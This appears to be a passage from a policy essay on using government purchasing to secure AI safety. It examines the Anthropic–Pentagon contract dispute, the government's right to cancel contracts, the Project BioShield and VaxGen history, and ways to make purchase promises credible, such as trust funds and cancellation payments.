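The majority's argument is stronger for future models. Katsas observed at the hearing that the AI the Pentagon would need three months later would be totally different from the version it had. Anthropic can't switch off a model it has already handed over, but it can decide what to train into the next one and whether to supply it. At the current pace of releases, a military that lost access to new versions would soon fall behind. The Pentagon does therefore depend on Anthropic, though it would depend just as much on any other developer.

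On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

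### One supplier's yes

Hegseth's remark about other vendors was accurate. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. Google and xAI also supplied models for the Pentagon's portal.

OpenAI negotiated some protections. It says the agreement allows all lawful uses but lets OpenAI run its own safeguards and keeps the models in the cloud, where the company can update them. The agreement bars the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, but the limit does add less by repeating existing rules than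 it would by going beyond them.

The Pentagon needed only one capable developer to accept its terms. Suppose there are four, and each has a 40% chance of accepting a given demand, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.6^4 = 87%

while the chance that all four accept is

0.4^4 = 2.6%

The first figure is enough for a department that wants a less restricted model for its own use, but a government that wants every frontier model to have a safeguard needs the second, unless it is content to change one developer's products. Developers don't really decide independently, because each worries about losing business to a rival that agrees. That pressure helped the Pentagon when it asked for less safety, and it could also help a government that asked for more.

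Developers might resist more effectively if they refused together, but an agreement among competitors about what to sell the government could break competition law. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, did file a brief together supporting Anthropic in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit while their employers supplied the Pentagon.

The dispute shows that a large public buyer will not necessarily ask for safer AI. The Pentagon, by far the largest federal buyer, used its buying power to remove Anthropic's restrictions. It wanted a model that would do what a commander asked, which is reasonable for a military. The people a surveillance programme would watch had no part in the negotiation. GSA made a similar demand of civilian suppliers in a draft clause until industry objected, and the companies that objected were also protecting their own interests.

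The dispute doesn't show that developers should decide how the government may use their models. Anthropic's limits happened to protect the public against two possible abuses, but another company might use the same freedom to refuse an inspection, or to deny its model to an agency whose policies it disliked. The Pentagon's objection to private vetoes is reasonable whether or not a particular veto protects the public.

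Congress could settle much of this by legislating. A contract for all lawful uses is only as permissive as the law, so a statute that banned mass surveillance with AI would restrict every such contract, including those already signed. No developer would lose business to a rival by respecting the ban. For safety properties that Congress leaves to purchasing, such as the protection of model weights, a body that won't use the model should write the conditions. CAISI or a similar agency would still have to consult the military, but it wouldn't lose a capability each time it insisted on a safeguard.

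## Whether a government's promise to buy can be believed

A developer that accepts a government's conditions still has to decide whether the government will buy as promised. It may have to spend heavily on secure buildings years before the first purchase, and in the United States the government can usually withdraw in the meantime.

### The right to cancel

Most federal contracts let the government cancel them "for convenience", without claiming that the supplier did anything wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) traces this power to the Civil War era, when the government wanted to stop buying supplies once the fighting ended. An agency only has to decide that cancelling is in the government's interest. Courts have accepted as reasons that the agency no longer needed the product, that costs had risen, or that its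 relationship with the supplier had broken down, as the Pentagon's did with Anthropic.

Agencies reported ending nearly 40,000 contracts in fiscal 2024, counting terminations for all reasons, according to GAO's *What Happens When a Government Contract is Terminated* (2025). Suppliers have no matching right to end a contract.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* sets what the government owes when it cancels a contract for commercial products or services, which probably include most AI models. The supplier gets the share of the price that matches the work it has done, plus any charges it can show resulted directly from the cancellation. As the law firm Pillsbury points out, it does not get the profit it expected from the rest of the contract.

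Suppose the government cancels the hypothetical $3 billion contract after the first of its three years. The developer keeps the $500 million profit from that year but loses the $1 billion it expected from the other two. It would also struggle to recover compliance costs it paid before the work began. If the government had announced a commitment without signing a contract, it would probably owe the developer nothing.

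A supplier can recover lost profits if it proves bad faith, but courts demand what one called "well-nigh irrefragable proof". Suppliers have occasionally won. In one case, an appeals board ruled that GSA breached its contract with a construction company by giving part of the job to another firm to get a better price. An AI developer might therefore have a claim if an agency dropped it merely to get the same service more cheaply. Its claim would be much weaker if a new administration no longer wanted the safety conditions.

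A promise to buy may also fail for lack of funding. Agencies normally contract for one year at a time, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.1* requires them to cancel a multi-year contract if Congress doesn't fund the later years.

### Project BioShield's ten-year fund

Congress tried to make a purchase promise more believable with Project BioShield, a programme created in 2004 to obtain vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attack. These products have few private buyers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could promise to buy a product up to eight years before it expected delivery. Congress set aside ten years of funding at the start, $5.593 billion, which HHS called "a secure funding source".

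But Congress kept the power to take the money back. By 2013 it had removed $2.291 billion, or 41%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. It cancelled only $25 million outright, and moved $1.825 billion to the development of similar products and the rest to pandemic flu and basic research. Most of the money stayed in the same field but changed from pull funding to push funding. A company that had begun work in 2004 in the hope of a sale would have found a much smaller fund by 2013.

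HHS committed the remaining $3.3 billion to contracts, so Congress took only money that HHS had not yet promised to any firm. A developer should therefore trust a signed contract more than a programme's announced budget.

### VaxGen's anthrax vaccine

HHS awarded BioShield's first contract, worth $877.5 million, to the small Californian company VaxGen in November 2004. VaxGen agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, at an average of $11.70 each, and to deliver the first 25 million within two years. The existing vaccine took six doses over 18 months, and HHS hoped the new one would take three. HHS would pay nothing until VaxGen delivered, so the company had to fund any unexpected development work itself.

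GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) found that one HHS official put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while VaxGen put it at 10% to 15%. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that stage typically had a 30% chance and was five to eight years from completion.

Even at 15%, the contract's expected revenue was only about $132 million. CIDRAP News, an infectious disease news service, reported that VaxGen spent more than $175 million on the vaccine, although separate government research contracts may have covered part of that. VaxGen officials told GAO that they had counted on HHS to be flexible about the deadline.

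In May 2006 HHS extended the schedule for VaxGen's anthrax vaccine but required more testing, according to CIDRAP News' *New anthrax vaccine for US stockpile to be delayed*. VaxGen asked for compensation for the changed requirements, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *VaxGen asks HHS for compensation after the agency modifies testing requirements*. HHS also gave VaxGen until 18 December to start its next human trial.

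On 3 November the FDA blocked that trial because it feared the vaccine would lose potency during the study. VaxGen presented more data in December, but the FDA found it insufficient. HHS cancelled the contract on 19 December "for default", meaning it held the company responsible (CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006)).

The following April, HHS agreed to reclassify the cancellation as a termination for convenience, and both sides dropped their claims. VaxGen announced that it would receive $11 million, but the money came from an earlier research contract. VaxGen (2007) recorded the payment in its quarterly accounts as the collection of outstanding bills. The company earned nothing from the $877.5 million contract and later sold the vaccine to Emergent BioSolutions, which made the older vaccine.

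### Who was at fault

GAO blamed both HHS and VaxGen. HHS awarded the contract before VaxGen had finished basic development work, and demanded a timetable that even a large manufacturer could not have met. VaxGen accepted terms it knew it would probably fail to meet.

GAO also found that neither side had known what evidence the vaccine would need. The contract required enough evidence for use in an emergency but left the FDA to decide how much was enough. The FDA published its first draft guidance in June 2005, seven months after the award and 14 months after bids were due. The government institute that funded VaxGen's research had assumed that a BioShield product would need to be about 30% of the way to a full licence, but it thought the guidance implied 85% to 90%.

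VaxGen also complained that it faced a higher standard than before. While the company was still developing its vaccine, HHS bought 10 million doses of the older one as a stopgap, and the FDA said it would use VaxGen's unlicensed vaccine only after those doses ran out.

HHS rejected much of this. It said the evidence needed had not changed, and the stopgap had only made the new vaccine less likely to be used. In its view, manufacturers are responsible for finding out what the FDA wants, and VaxGen did not ask about emergency use until December 2005. The FDA answered the next month. HHS also noted that VaxGen had submitted plans projecting success, and that companies consulted in 2003 had thought the timetable achievable.

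HHS is right that VaxGen should have asked sooner, but GAO has the stronger argument about the contract. A fixed price and a two-year deadline made little sense when nobody knew which tests the vaccine had to pass. Clearer rules might not have been enough, though, because VaxGen's spokesman accepted that the potency problem needed more work.

HHS did not refuse to pay for a finished vaccine, but GAO reported that other biotechnology companies now doubted whether the government could define what it wanted. A developer considering a purchase commitment with AI safety requirements would have the same reason to ask whether the government will change the safety test, as well as whether it will pay.

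### Paying before delivery

On the day HHS cancelled the contract, President Bush signed a law that changed BioShield's payment terms. HHS may now pay up to half of a contract's value when a company reaches agreed development milestones. On a contract the size of VaxGen's, that could be about $439 million before delivery. The government loses this money if the product later fails. HHS also began requiring bidders to show that they had consulted the FDA early.

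By 2014 HHS had awarded BioShield contracts for 12 products, although the country still lacked defences against many of the agents the government considered most dangerous. Several of the contracts predated the new payment terms, so milestone payments can't explain all of the awards.

Milestone payments would suit AI safety work that an inspector can check in stages. A government could pay a developer for finishing a secure building and again when the building passed inspection.

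A government award doesn't protect a company from a change of administration. In January 2025 HHS added $590 million to a $176 million award to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines. By late February, under a new health secretary who had called Covid-19 vaccines deadly, HHS was reviewing the award. On 28 May, about four months after expanding the award, HHS ended the late-stage funding and its own right to buy the vaccine, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS axes Moderna's $590M pandemic bird flu vaccine contract*. The cancelled awards were worth $766 million in total, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration cancels $766 million contract with Moderna to develop vaccine* (2025).

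### Ways to make a promise firmer

Each way of strengthening a promise takes some freedom away from the government that makes it.

| Device | What it protects the supplier from | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Several years' funding in one law | A later Congress that simply fails to provide money | Money it might want for something newer |
| Money held in trust | Budget cuts and changes of administration | The right to take the money back |
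| Independent judge of qualification | A buyer that rejects a good product to avoid paying | The final say on whether a product is good enough |
| Minimum purchase | Low demand | Freedom to buy less, or to buy something better |
| Payment on cancellation | Losing what it spent on preparation | A known sum if plans change |

Multi-year contracts also have drawbacks for people outside the programme. In testimony about Coast Guard ships, the Congressional Research Service (2016) warned that such contracts limit future Congresses' choices. If money runs short, the cuts fall more heavily on programmes without them.

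The pneumococcal vaccine commitment combined several of these devices. The World Bank held the donors' money, and an independent committee checked the vaccines. Dalberg still judged the financial guarantee "relatively weak", partly because Gavi had to raise more money in 2011. Three of the four manufacturers Dalberg interviewed agreed that legally binding pledges were essential, but all three would have preferred guaranteed purchases.

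The World Bank would be unlikely to host an American commitment to buy safer AI. CGD suggests that development banks host commitments that fit their work, but notes that many commitments fall outside the banks' mandates or are too small to justify a separate trust fund. In 2026 it proposed a permanent "AMC bank" for such cases. The bank would write standard contracts, arrange independent checks and make the payments. Both the firms relying on its promises and the funders providing its money would have to trust it.

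CGD leaves open who would host the bank. If a government department hosted it, a new minister might be able to close it or redirect its funds. An independent bank's promises would be more believable, but a government could not easily recover its deposit if a safety requirement turned out to be pointless. Standard contracts would save less time for AI than for vaccines, because the AI terms would need frequent changes.

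### New AI rules every six months

In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Between March 2024 and October 2026, federal buyers received six sets of instructions, about one every six months: two memos under Biden, then under Trump a replacement purchasing memo, two rounds of rules on "unbiased" models, and GSA's standard clause.

Most of the later rules added requirements rather than reversing earlier ones, but the safety conditions that Biden attached to leases of federal land for AI data centres lasted only about six months.

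Building a secure data centre takes much longer than the recent gap between sets of government instructions. The draft SL5 standard came out in March 2026 with a target of 2028 or 2029. At the recent pace, the government would issue four to six more sets of instructions by then. A facility that opened in spring 2029 would also open under a new president.

The lead time for training depends on the method. A developer can perhaps adjust a model's refusals within the seven weeks between releases, so it risks little if the rule changes next year. An unproven method, such as one for making deception detectable, could take years, and the developer can't know how many.

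Britain's commitment to buy chips remained in place from its announcement until contracts were signed. But the government narrowed it to inference chips before signing, so a start-up that had begun designing a training chip in response to the announcement would have lost its chance at a contract.

Laws are harder to change than memos. In 2025, Congress instructed the Pentagon to set security standards for the AI it buys. The Pentagon can't withdraw that instruction, but it doesn't promise any purchases.

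### The danger of buying an old model

Governments have good reasons to avoid firm promises. If a government had agreed in early 2026 to buy a named model for three years, its staff would already be using an outdated product. A fixed safety test can also go out of date.

BioShield had a milder version of this problem. HHS bought so much of the older anthrax vaccine that GAO expected more than $100 million worth to expire each year unless the armed forces used it first. HHS replied that sharing the stock would save at most $25 million a year, and that a stockpile is not wasted just because nobody needed it. That is a fair defence of insurance against an anthrax attack, but a poor one for paying for an AI model that staff had stopped using.

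US rules are already intended to prevent such mistakes. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a multi-year contract is meant for products that have a stable design and no excessive technical risk, and for a need that should stay much the same. A frontier model doesn't meet these conditions, though a guarded building with a slow data link comes much closer.

The government could compromise by promising to buy for less time, but a shorter promise may not persuade a developer to invest. Suppose a developer must spend $600 million upfront on a secure facility. Two years later, the government starts buying $1 billion of AI services a year for three years, which gives the developer $500 million in annual profit before the cost of the facility. If there is a 5% chance each year that the government will cancel, the developer can expect about $1.22 billion in profit from the purchases, so it builds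 the facility. If the government promises only the first year of purchases, the developer can expect only $429 million, so it doesn't build because that wouldn't cover the cost of the facility.

A one-year promise can still work for late changes to a model or for giving testers access, which cost less and take less time, but it fails for the long-term investments that most need an advance promise.

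The government could also commit to a class of product, promising to buy from whichever current models meet its conditions. Each new release could then replace the last, so the government wouldn't be tied to an obsolete model, and developers would keep competing. The specification could still become obsolete, so the contract would need a panel with limited power to tighten the tests. The government would also be no less likely to cancel. If the chance of cancellation in the example rose from 5% to 25% a year, the expected profit from the full three years would fall to $488 million, and the developer would decline.

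### Paying to leave

The government can promise to cover the developer's preparation costs if it cancels, rather than promise never to cancel. Federal multi-year contracts already have a limited version of this, called a cancellation ceiling, which falls as the supplier earns back its costs. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations assumes that one-off costs make up 10% of a five-year contract's price. The ceiling is 7% of the price in the second year, then 4%, 2% and 1% in the next three years.

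In the secure facility example, the government could promise to pay the developer $600 million if it cancelled before the first year of purchases ended, $400 million after one year and $200 million after two. Even with a 25% chance of cancellation each year, the developer's expected profit and cancellation payments would total about $893 million, so the developer would build. The government could cancel at any time by paying at most $600 million, a fifth of the $3 billion it had promised to spend.

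The developer might exaggerate its costs, or use the facility for other customers after the government had paid for it. The contract should cap the payment, let auditors check the bills, and deduct the value of any commercial use. The payment would also not cover sales lost while a model waited for testing. In an earlier example, those lost sales cost the developer far more than compliance did.

Developers would also have to believe the government's promise to make a cancellation payment. The government could put the $600 million in trust, which would tie up much less money than depositing the whole purchase price. Congress could also require extra compensation when an agency cancels a particular class of contract, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions. And the government could lease the secure site that houses the model. GSA's property leases often can't be ended until a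 fixed number of months has passed, so a developer could count on rent until then even if the government stopped buying the model.
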